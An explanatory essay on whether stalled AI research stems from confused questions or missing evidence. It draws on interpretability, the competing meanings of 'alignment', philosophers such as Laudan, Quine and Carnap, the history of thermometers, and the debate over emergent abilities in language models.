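# Conceptual confusion and empirical difficulty as causes of stalled AI research

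## What can bring a line of research to a halt?

Research on artificial intelligence sometimes stalls even though people keep working on it. The researchers may know exactly what they want to find out but be unable to get the evidence, because the experiment costs too much or their tools are too weak. Or they may have plenty of evidence but a faulty question, one that uses a key word with no settled meaning or assumes something false. Better experiments can supply missing evidence, but a faulty question has to be rethought, and more experiments of the same kind will not fix it. The two situations can look much alike to the researchers, because in both they keep getting results that don't answer their question.

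### Networks, probes and alignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made up of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The numbers the network computes this way for a given input are its activations. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Developers design this training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, one small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and researchers worked out only afterwards that its method was built on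 Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. One of its oldest tools is the linear probe. For example, a researcher feeds the network thousands of sentences, half of them in the past tense, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a cut-off, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If it succeeds on new sentences, the layer holds information about tense in a form that is easy to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. It adds that researchers must still be careful about what they infer from the presence of information. This care is warranted because a network may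 hold information that it never uses.

Alignment can mean research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or the property that this research aims to give them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the second sense, defining alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

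### Stalls and slow progress

A research programme is a line of work by several people over years, held together by shared questions, methods and assumptions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the term more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he defined a programme as a sequence of theories with a common "hard core", which its supporters protect by changing the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if its theories kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if not. This test is hard to apply to much of AI research, where few theories make predictions as exact as those of celestial mechanics, but a looser one is enough here. A stall is a period in which continued effort brings a programme no closer to answering its main question, even if its metrics improve. The definition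 includes continued effort because a programme that everyone has left has ended rather than stalled.

Slow progress is different from a stall, though the difference may be visible only over a long period. Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun in 1543. If it does, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over a year, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838. They knew all along what observation would count, and each time a better instrument showed no shift, they learned that the shift, if it existed, was smaller than they had supposed. It is fair to say that the research stalled when the instruments were not improving, but that it progressed slowly over the whole period.

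Metrics are a poor guide to whether conceptual confusion or empirical difficulty is holding up a line of research. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that the metrics used to grade explanations of networks often track proxies such as sparsity (roughly, how few parts an explanation uses) rather than causal validity (whether those parts really produce the behaviour). A group could halve the number of parts every year without learning any more about whether its explanations are true.

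The founders of AI did not define intelligence. According to Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, their successors replaced it with particular abilities, such as problem-solving and the use of language, and what counted as intelligence changed each time machines mastered a task. The machines improved enormously, so researchers who mainly wanted to build useful systems saw no stall, while those who wanted to know what intelligence is learned little from the scores. It therefore makes sense to call a programme stalled only with respect to a stated question.

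### Faults in the question

Conceptual confusion is a fault in how a question is framed, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot fix it.

The most familiar cause is an unclear concept. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that "alignment" refers to three different ideas: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not feed harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own at humanity's expense. Suppose a new training method makes a language model state fewer falsehoods. The model is now better aligned in the first sense. Someone worried about an AI takeover may reply that the method has made a possibly hostile system more competent, which is a step backwards without specific countermeasures. People who hold these two views can dispute whether alignment improved even if they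 agree on every measurement.

An unexamined assumption is a claim that the research relies on but nobody has stated or tested. Many interpretability methods end with a researcher labeling part of a network with a word or phrase. That step assumes that the network's internal categories match those of human language, but according to *Interpretability as Alignment*, the evidence suggests that the match is often indirect. Much early work also assumed that single neurons are the natural parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers came to doubt this when they found that a single neuron can seem to respond to several different kinds of thing. Many of them turned instead to sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

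A line of research can also stall because its question is malformed, meaning that it has no correct answer as posed. Eighteenth-century chemists asked about the properties of phlogiston, a substance they believed burning bodies gave off. The theory of oxygen could only "obviate" these questions, as the philosopher Koertge (1981) puts it in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, by challenging what they presupposed. An AI counterpart is asking for *the* explanation of a network's behaviour, which presupposes that there is only one. By contrast, the question of how well a model scores on a fixed set of tasks, by a fixed measure of error, has one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's known troubles to non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit the data equally well. If a new kind of measurement could separate these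 explanations, the trouble was at least partly a lack of evidence, which is one reason to doubt that conceptual confusion and empirical difficulty are sharply distinct.

### Obstacles to the evidence

Empirical difficulty is an obstacle to getting the evidence that would answer a well-framed question. The most obvious obstacle is a lack of resources. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the resources needed to interpret models will grow faster than the models' capabilities, which alone could put a full understanding of future systems out of reach.

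Weak instruments are another obstacle. Circuit discovery methods are meant to trace which parts of a network work together to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) objects that their findings are currently on the level of "layers 7 and 9 interact together". An engineer who wants to know why a model refused a harmless request can do very little with such a finding, even though the question is sensible.

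Researchers may also lack access to the system's internals. Sharkey and colleagues note that artificial minds allow a degree of access and control that no biological brain does. However, only people who have the model's weights get this access. A company that offers its model only through a website or an API usually keeps the weights private, so outsiders can study what the model writes but cannot train a probe on its activations.

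The last obstacle is a lack of ground truth, meaning known answers to check results against. When a network sorts photographs, people can label the photographs and count the mistakes. Nobody has a comparable answer key for explanations of how the network sorts them, and *Interpretability as Alignment* lists the lack of standard benchmarks for explanation quality among the field's gaps. This obstacle overlaps with the conceptual ones. *Rigor in AI* (2025) holds that researchers must clarify their concepts before they can measure rigorously, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile a key of correct explanations before researchers agree on what an explanation has to do.

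### Causes of neither kind

Some programmes stop for reasons that neither clearer concepts nor better data would remove, such as hard mathematics. A neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so theorists could in principle predict its behaviour exactly. In practice, Nguyen writes, they face millions or even trillions of parameters, deeply nested nonlinear functions, and a training objective that is not convex, meaning its error landscape is not a single bowl with one lowest point. A conjecture about such a network can be clear and need no experiment, yet still be too hard to prove.

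Too few people and bad incentives can also halt a line of research. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, described how work that tests ideas on existing systems had far outgrown work that tries to clarify the ideas. Applied work used skills that universities teach, and it could appear at the large machine-learning conferences, which almost never accepted conceptual papers. Conceptual work depended on "a trickle of new people". This is one participant's account from 2021, written to argue for a position, but it shows how a programme devoted to clarifying concepts could stall for lack of staff, without being confused itself.

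### Laudan's two kinds of problem and Wittgenstein's complaint

Philosophers drew distinctions like this one long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan held that science aims to solve problems, which are either empirical or conceptual. Empirical problems are those scientists treat as being about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall to earth with such regularity. Conceptual problems belong to a theory and do not exist apart from it. According to Moser's summary in *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (1991), a theory has an internal conceptual problem if it is inconsistent or excessively vague, and an external one if it fits badly with another theory that people have good reason to accept. Laudan judged a theory by adding up the empirical problems it solved, weighted by importance, and subtracting its conceptual problems and its anomalies.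 An anomaly is an empirical problem that a rival theory has solved and this one has not.

Laudan thought that philosophers had neglected conceptual problems. Koertge disputes this because hardly any empiricist ever denied the importance of clarity and consistency. Her objection to his definition of an empirical problem matters more for AI. On that definition, an empirical problem need not concern anything real, as long as somebody believes that it does. Koertge imagines a neighbour who thinks that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. By Laudan's definition, the neighbour has an empirical problem. For diagnosing a stall, however, his question counts as malformed, and watching the corn-picker will never answer it. Laudan's distinction between empirical and conceptual problems therefore can't be applied unchanged to stalled research, because he classifies a problem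 by what it is about, whereas the diagnosis of a stall depends on what would remove it.

In a remark from the late 1940s, which long stood at the end of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that psychology's youth explained its barrenness. He blamed the fact that "in psychology, there are experimental methods and conceptual confusion". Majetschak (2021), in *A misleading parallel*, traces this diagnosis to Wittgenstein's view of grammar. "I believe in free will" has the same form as "I beat the stone", so people assume that believing is also a process, but an inner one, and leave its nature for later research to discover. The experiments then rely on this decisive assumption without testing it.

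Wittgenstein's verdict on psychology is severe, and it is incomplete because he never said how one should study the mind instead, as Majetschak admits. But he did notice that having an experimental method makes people think they have the means to get rid of whatever troubles them, and this holds well beyond psychology.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The dispute over whether language models understand what they write is, according to Nguyen, less about the facts than about the criterion for understanding. Some people look only at performance, others require the right kind of internal organisation, and others require a connection between words and perception or action. Suppose a laboratory mistakes this for a shortage of evidence and pays for a large new set of written tests, which the model passes. Those who judge by performance will feel confirmed, but those who require a connection with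 perception will be unmoved, because written tests have no bearing on their criterion. The laboratory will have spent its money without bringing the dispute any closer to resolution. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the tests still produce scores that lead to papers.

The opposite mistake is to argue about concepts when a measurement would answer the question. An astronomer in 1700 who blamed the failure to observe a shift in the stars on a confused idea of motion could have spent a career on definitions, when the question needed a better telescope. In AI the measurement is often much easier to make. A researcher can find out whether a probe trained on English sentences also works on French ones by running it, and no essay on the nature of representation will settle that. Nguyen, who wants more conceptual care in AI, grants that clarification alone cannot determine whether a system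 genuinely reasons or understands. adamShimi, who was defending conceptual research, thought that success in it alone would leave the field with a very good abstract idea of what to do but no way of putting it into practice in time.

A research programme can have more than one of these problems at once. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. In such cases, a team may correct a false assumption, see no gain because its tools are still too weak, and wrongly conclude that the assumption was correct.

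## Can a fault in a question be separated from a gap in the facts?

Logicians have precisely described one kind of faulty question, the kind that presupposes something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Belnap and Steel (1976) held that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a correct answer only when that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it didn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, and the helpful reply is the correction "The meeting did not take place."

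Whether the meeting took place is a matter of fact that anyone can check in the secretary's diary. So a faulty question sometimes calls for a different kind of evidence from what people have been collecting, rather than for philosophical reflection.

### Questions without a correct answer

The fault in a why-question can be harder to see. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that anyone who asks why something happened is asking why it happened rather than something else, and that the question has an answer only if some relevant factor favours what happened over the alternatives. Suppose that ten people have untreated syphilis and that one of them, John, develops paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause. If paresis strikes such patients purely by chance, "Why John rather than the other nine?" has no answer, although "Why John rather than Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis?" can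 be answered by pointing to John's syphilis. A doctor who does not know that chance decides the matter may think the answer to the first question is merely missing and spend years looking for it.

In the 1960s Sylvain Bromberger used the term "p-predicament" for the situation of people who believe that a question has a right answer but see decisive objections to every answer they can think of. One of his examples was why a kettle hums just before the water boils. Someone who knows nothing about vapour bubbles may reject every explanation that comes to mind, but the question has a right answer, which is that bubbles form at the hot bottom and collapse as they rise into cooler water. A chemist who wondered how much phlogiston weighs could have been in the same predicament, since metals get heavier when they burn and phlogiston would have to weigh less than nothing. That question had no answer,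 because phlogiston does not exist. Being in a p-predicament therefore shows that a person lacks an idea, but not whether they need an answer or a better question.

*Wrong Questions* suggests a sharper cue, which is that a question is probably faulty if nobody can imagine a concrete state of the world that would answer it. People can argue endlessly about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound, because nothing in the forest determines whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or someone's hearing them. The cue works well for disputes about words, but the kettle example shows that people may be unable to imagine an answer only because they haven't learned enough yet. Practical tests for a stall therefore have to look at more than what the researchers can imagine.

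When a question is faulty, a better one may still address the curiosity behind it. Maitzen (2012) argues that "Why is there anything?", taken at face value, is a pseudo-question, and recommends instead asking the well-posed questions people may have in mind, which science could in principle answer.

### Experiments on the meanings of words

Some questions can be answered correctly without an experiment. Following Jan Smedslund, psychologists call a study pseudo-empirical if it tests by experiment what already follows from the meanings of the words. Smedslund, Arnulf and Smedslund (2022), in *Is psychological science progressing?*, give the example of the claim that people who experience something unexpected will be surprised. If "surprised" means having experienced something unexpected, no experiment could disprove the claim. A researcher who met an unsurprised person would conclude that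 this person had expected the event.

The three authors think the fault is common, and tried to measure it. They collected 1,565 psychology articles that reported explained variance, the share of the differences in one variable that other variables account for. The average was 42.8 per cent, and it had not risen since 1956. They then gave the wording of the questionnaires from 50 of these studies to a program that estimates how similar texts are in meaning. In 47 of the 50, the program could separate the groups of questions that the original researchers had treated as different variables, without any data from respondents. One study in the collection had asked people how likely they were to *plan* to eat fish for dinner and how likely they were to *expect* to. These questions are so close in meaning that a correlation between the answers is not a discovery.

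The authors calculated from the wording alone an explained variance of about 40 per cent, close to the real average. This match is weaker than it looks, because they divided one set of correlations by another and treated the result as explained variance, which is normally a *squared* correlation, and because their figures for single studies range from 8 to 95 per cent. They also argue that no other outcome was really conceivable, and if they are right, their survey is itself close to being pseudo-empirical.

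*What are we really measuring?* (Liu, 2026) proposes treating a questionnaire as suspect if a language model trained only on text can reproduce at least 80 per cent of the variance in people's responses. Liu is promoting a rival framework for measurement and admits that the threshold is only a rule of thumb. A deeper problem is that language models learn from what people have written about their lives. If "frustrated" and "angry" often occur together, this may be because the words overlap in meaning or because frustrated people often get angry. Word statistics can't separate these two explanations. A questionnaire that a model can imitate may add little to what people had already written down, but its findings need not be true by definition.

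### Misleading names

Programmers can settle a question by accident when they name the parts of a program. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Suppose a researcher who wants to find out what understanding a language involves writes a program and names its main loop UNDERSTAND. The researcher has, in effect, answered the question by choosing a label. Readers of the code will see understanding at work in the loop, although the computer would run in exactly the same way if the loop had any other name.

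McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that G0034 carries out part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* quotes another of his cases, in which a program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, and it is harder to believe that the program knows anything about happiness.

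Renaming removes a bad reason to think that a program understands, but it isn't evidence that the program doesn't understand. A program that answered every question about a story correctly would still do so under any other name. The renaming test therefore doesn't support the further claim in Dr. Dobb's that programs will never understand language as people do.

AI researchers still borrow words from human psychology. *Rigor in AI* gives the example of "hallucination", which researchers have used for output that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, is not in the input, or is not in the training data. Suppose a model summarises a news story and adds the correct date of an event, which the story left out. The summary contains a hallucination if the word means content that is not in the input, but not if it means factual error. Two teams using these different definitions could test one model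 on the same stories and report very different rates, and a larger sample would not remove the difference.

According to *Rigor in AI*, conceptual rigour requires researchers to state which concept they are studying, narrow it to an explicit definition that suits the work, and choose a term whose other meanings will not mislead. "Hallucination" is a poor choice of term however carefully a team defines it, because in ordinary usage only something that perceives can hallucinate.

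### Quine's objection

These diagnoses all depend on separating what words mean from how the world is. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that no sharp line divides the two. Many philosophers had thought that "All bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning alone, while "All bachelors are untidy" depends on the facts. Quine asked what makes a sentence true by meaning. The obvious answer is that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, but every account of synonymy he considered either failed or relied on the notion it was meant to explain.

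Quine's other argument concerns testing. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment can refute a hypothesis in isolation. If a hypothesis and two assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of the three is false, but logic does not determine which. Quine extended this to everything people believe, including definitions. A scientist can keep any statement by changing enough others, and no statement is immune to revision. Hilary Putnam later gave the example of kinetic energy. Physicists had long treated the formula ½mv² almost as a definition, but after Einstein they replaced it with one that gives nearly the same values at low speeds and much larger ones near the speed of light. It is hard to see what could settle whether they discovered a fact about energy or changed the meaning of the word, or why the answer should matter to a physicist.

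If Quine is right, the question of whether a stall is conceptual or empirical may have no definite answer. The usual defence of the distinction is that a difference of degree is still a difference. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson (1956) compared two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe it, but we know what would convince us. If someone says the child is an adult, we don't know what the speaker means, so we don't ask for evidence. People sort new examples the same way without having learned a list, so they must be responding to something, even if nobody can define it.

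Distinguishing a fault in the question from a gap in the facts is useful for stalled research only if it predicts which remedy will work before anyone tries it. Calling a stall conceptual after a new definition has ended it predicts nothing. In clear cases, the prediction can be made in advance. For example, anyone who knows the competing definitions of hallucination can predict that the two teams with the news stories will stop disagreeing once each states its definition, and that more stories would not settle the disagreement.

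The predictions don't settle cases in the middle of the range. Smedslund and colleagues treat "if P is angry, then P is frustrated" as part of the logic of ordinary language. But a psychologist might meet people who are angry about an injustice to strangers and who deny being frustrated. One could count them as counterexamples or say that the injustice frustrated their wish for a fair world. Neither interviewing more angry people nor consulting a dictionary would settle which description to choose.

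### How thermometers came to measure temperature

The history of the thermometer, which Hasok Chang reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a harder test of the defence. It begins with a question, "At what temperature does water boil?", that wrongly presupposes a single answer, when the boiling point depends on the conditions. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that in 1776 the Royal Society had to appoint a committee because even the best thermometers disagreed about the boiling point by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Investigators found that the temperature of steam at standard pressure was a more reliable reference point.

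Once instrument makers had marked the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, they could divide the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. But thermometers with different fluids still gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26, according to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*.

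The right fluid was presumably the one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but it seemed impossible to find out which fluid did. Nobody can see temperature directly, so investigators infer it from something visible, such as the height *h* of a column of fluid, using a law, T = f(h), that gives the temperature for each height. To test the law, they must compare heights with known temperatures. But they know temperatures only from thermometers, and to trust a thermometer they must already have assumed such a law.

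De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!" he concluded. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, whatever its temperature. John Dalton denied this and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. More mixing experiments could not have refuted either of them, because De Luc's calculations depended on the assumption in dispute.

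Theory did not settle which fluid a thermometer should use either. Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. From this he derived that the pressure of a gas is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature to ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas and c the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Pressure divided by temperature is then proportional to ρ, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas grows in exact proportion to its temperature, which would make air the right fluid. But caloric does not exist, and even those who believed in it did not know the exact force between its particles.

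An operationalist, who holds that each kind of thermometer defines its own quantity, would have called the question of which fluid was right malformed, while a realist would have said it had an answer that nobody could reach.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress without settling that dispute. He stopped asking which thermometer was correct and checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed. If temperature is a real property, it has only one value in a given situation, so when two mercury thermometers disagree, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right value. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus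 to correct for the small amount of air in its thin tubes. NYU defends this by arguing that any error there was slight and that he was checking only whether the final readings agreed.

Regnault had not shown that air expands evenly. If two kinds of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed, he could not have used his method to choose between them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular fluid. He based the definition on the theory of heat engines, then revised it in the light of James Joule's work on energy. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that experiments by Joule and Thomson established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with this new scale. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from standards they cannot fully justify, learn something by using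 them, and then correct the standards.

As far as anyone could tell in 1800, the stall in thermometer research was conceptual, because nobody had settled what would make a reading correct. More experiments with mixtures would not have helped, yet an experimenter got the research moving again with a different kind of experiment. The difference of degree between questions of meaning and questions of fact therefore supports only the modest advice to stop collecting the same kind of data.

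*Rigor in AI* demands that definitions come before measurement, though it allows that choices of method can also limit the concepts. Regnault's case also counts against this demand, because he measured rigorously while assuming little more about temperature than that it has one value at a time. Interpretability researchers, who also lack known correct answers to check against, can copy him by running a method twice on the same network and comparing the explanations. If the explanations disagree, at least one run has missed something, though agreement would not prove them right.

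### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap used the step from "warm" to "temperature" as a model of how concepts improve. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he called the procedure explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one made for a purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses. It should also be exact, fruitful (people can state many general laws with it), and as simple as these other requirements allow. Zoologists, for example, replaced an everyday notion of fish that included whales with a narrower one, because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more in common than all the animals that live in water. Explication resembles what some alignment researchers call deconfusion, research meant to let people think about a subject without talking nonsense, but it is stricter.

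Carnap thought an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not, strictly speaking, right or wrong. Someone who explicates a word proposes a use for it, and doesn't need to separate what the word meant all along from what people believed about the world. Quine's objection therefore does little to undermine explication, and Quine himself approved of the practice.

Strawson complained that this changes the subject, since people puzzled by an everyday concept will still be puzzled by it after getting an exact substitute. The complaint is strong when someone asks whether a language model *understands* what it writes, because a score on a substitute may not answer their question. It is much weaker for "hallucination". A company that summarises contracts can define the word as any statement the contract does not support, and a service that answers medical questions can define it as any false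 statement. Neither loses much if its definition differs from what people vaguely meant before.

Fruitfulness is the hardest of Carnap's demands to judge in advance, so explication depends partly on experiment. In the 1770s, De Luc could have defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows. This would have been simple, apparently exact and close to ordinary use. It was not clear that the definition would give the same hot oven two temperatures until Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass.

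## What signs tell one kind of stall from the other?

A team whose research has stalled has to choose between rethinking its question and paying for better evidence. Seven tests can help it judge which is more likely to work before it spends the money. Several need no new experiments, but all seven can mislead.

### Suppose every experiment were free

One test is to have the researchers imagine they could run any experiment for free. Each writes down which results would lead them to answer the question one way and which the other. If they all write down the same results, the question is probably well framed and they only lack the evidence. If they write down different results, or can't think of any, a bigger budget is unlikely to help.

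In statistics, the estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it exactly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that interpretability researchers often leave it unstated. Suppose a team wants to know where a language model represents refusal, its tendency to turn down harmful requests. The team might be looking for a layer whose activations predict refusal, or for one where changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. These can be different layers. A team that hasn't chosen between the two searches could run unlimited experiments for years without settling where refusal is represented.

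This test can wrongly suggest a conceptual fault when people merely lack an idea, as with the humming kettle. It can also miss a fault. For example, a laboratory may write down "a score above 90 per cent on a reasoning test" as the deciding result, although its critics think the reasoning test measures memory. It is therefore best to work with someone who disagrees, and to count a result as deciding only if both sides would accept it.

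### Ban the disputed word

William James described a quarrel about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on the trunk that keeps the tree between them. He does if "goes round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being first in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to quarrel about.

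It is often hard to spot the two meanings as James did, but David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a method that doesn't require it. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If they don't, it was probably only about the word. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests calling one party's definition X₁ and the other's X₂, and checking whether they disagree about either.

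Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a new training method has improved a model's alignment. They could write alignment₁ for reliably doing the tasks people set and alignment₂ for not pursuing goals of its own at humanity's expense. If they then agree about alignment₁ but not about alignment₂, their remaining disagreement is about facts and is much clearer than before.

Chalmers describes an exception that he thinks is rare. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers could not restate a moral dispute without it, but the dispute might still be real. For him, whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it, since two people may disagree only about a word while another two, using the same sentence, disagree about the facts.

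Declaring a merely verbal dispute over can be too hasty in a stalled research programme, although Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this would seem to be the right thing to do. Two astronomers may agree on every fact about Pluto and still need to decide which definition of "planet" would be more useful for astronomy. Chalmers sets such disagreements aside as being about language, but Carnap's explication is meant to resolve them, and a programme may stay stalled until its members choose a definition.

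### Measure the same thing differently

In the third test, researchers rescore the same data using another reasonable operational definition and check whether their finding still holds. If it doesn't, the finding depended on the first definition, and more data scored that way would only have confirmed it.

The best-known example in AI is "emergent abilities". Around 2022, researchers reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite three-digit addition, where a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 8 per cent of the sums right and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This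 unpredictability worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected that the apparent emergence came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits, and many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If an answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

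| Probability of getting one token right | Probability of getting all 10 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, the probability *p* of getting one token right rises by about a quarter, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The average number of wrong tokens falls linearly as *p* rises.

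To relate this to model size, Schaeffer and his co-authors assumed that the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, falls smoothly as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). If tokens are independent, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability about *p*^*L*, and it contains about *L*(1 − *p*) wrong tokens. They admit that tokens are not independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

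"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models from 2020 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match scores rose suddenly as the models got larger. The improvement became smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer). The scoring explanation also implied that small models with a score of zero had merely faced too few questions. For example, a model with a 0.5 probability of getting each token right gets all 10 tokens right about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of 200 questions would probably record no success. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

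In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gave a point if the model put the most probability on the correct option. This share may partly reflect how often BIG-Bench used those metrics. A direct check on LaMDA, another family of models, is better evidence. The apparent jumps in ability disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also created an apparent jump in small image networks, which had improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, by counting only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff. They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities were mirages, but did not rule out emergence altogether.

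### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and his co-authors object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A finding can therefore disappear in the third test because the second definition is worse than the first. They also object that one smooth-looking graph uses a logarithmic scale, which disguises a rise in accuracy from below 10 per cent to nearly 100. However, the formula *p*^*L* predicts a steep rise like this one. If both sides avoid the word "emergent", they can agree that accuracy rose steeply while errors per token fell smoothly. The remaining question, whether anyone could have predicted the large model's score from those of the smaller models, is factual.

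Some jumps seem to remain when the metric changes. Translation from French to English is a common example, but a weak one, because the evidence uses a metric called BLEU, which Schaeffer and colleagues show is prone to sharp changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a better example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. All three models scored about 25 per cent, the score for guessing, until their loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, however, was already improving before the loss reached that threshold, so the choice of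 metric made some difference even here.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small networks at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. When the networks had to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training, the runs at many sizes split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. Researchers who plot one run per size can therefore get a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance. On a counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the straightest. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring had not created them.

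Other researchers have looked for a cause inside the network. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models with public copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, the model learned new attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version from before the jump, that version gained most of the missing performance.

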